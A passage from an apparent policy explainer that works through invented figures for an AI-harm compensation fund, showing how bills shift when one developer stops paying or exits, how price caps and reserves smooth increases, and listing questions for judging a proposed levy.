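Meanwhile people keep running D's models, and their victims keep filing claims. If the fund still has to raise $1,000 million, the other three developers pay 20.7% more. A's bill rises by $67.2 million, B's by $53.1 million and C's by $50.9 million. They split the total according to their own units of risk, so raising D's hazard rate from 2 to 8 would change their bills only if the fund also raised its estimate of claims.

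Under a fixed rate, A, B and C would pay the same as before, and the fund would be $171.2 million short. That seems fairer to the three developers, but victims would bear the shortfall unless someone else covered it.

Before sending out larger bills, the administrator should check whether the developer's exit also removed the risk. If D had kept its weights private and then shut down its service, most of the expected loss from its models would have gone too, and the administrator should then have lowered the total by $171.2 million, after allowing for users who switch to A, B or C. But D released its weights, so its models stay in use and the claims continue.

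The cap on the unit price helps here too, but it only delays the full increase. With a 10% limit, the three developers pay $911.6 million in the first year and the reserve supplies the other $88.4 million. In the second year the price can rise the rest of the way, and the three developers pay the full cost. This gives the administrator about a year to collect from the cloud providers that host D's models, or to obtain the public money that should cover what nobody else can pay.

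If B halves its hazard rate in the same year that D stops paying, A's bill rises 43% from the year before, to $464.5 million, even though A did nothing differently. With the 10% cap, the reserve would have to supply $229.6 million in that one year. A fund that promises such a cap therefore needs a reserve of at least a few hundred million dollars before it sends out its first bills.

### Questions to ask about a proposed levy

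Anyone judging a real proposal can put invented numbers into its formula, as above, and ask:

1. If one developer halves its danger, how much of the prevented loss does it save, and how soon?
2. If all developers become safer, does the total fall, and who decides that the improvement is real?
3. If a developer grows tenfold in a year, does it pay for the growth, or do its rivals?
4. If the raters are wrong by a factor of two, how far does each bill move, and can the developers see the data they would need for an appeal?
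5. If a developer doesn't pay, who does, and up to what limit?
6. Does a developer that finds and reports its own incidents pay less than one that doesn't look?
7. How large a reserve do the caps, refunds and unpaid bills require, and where does the money come from in the first year?
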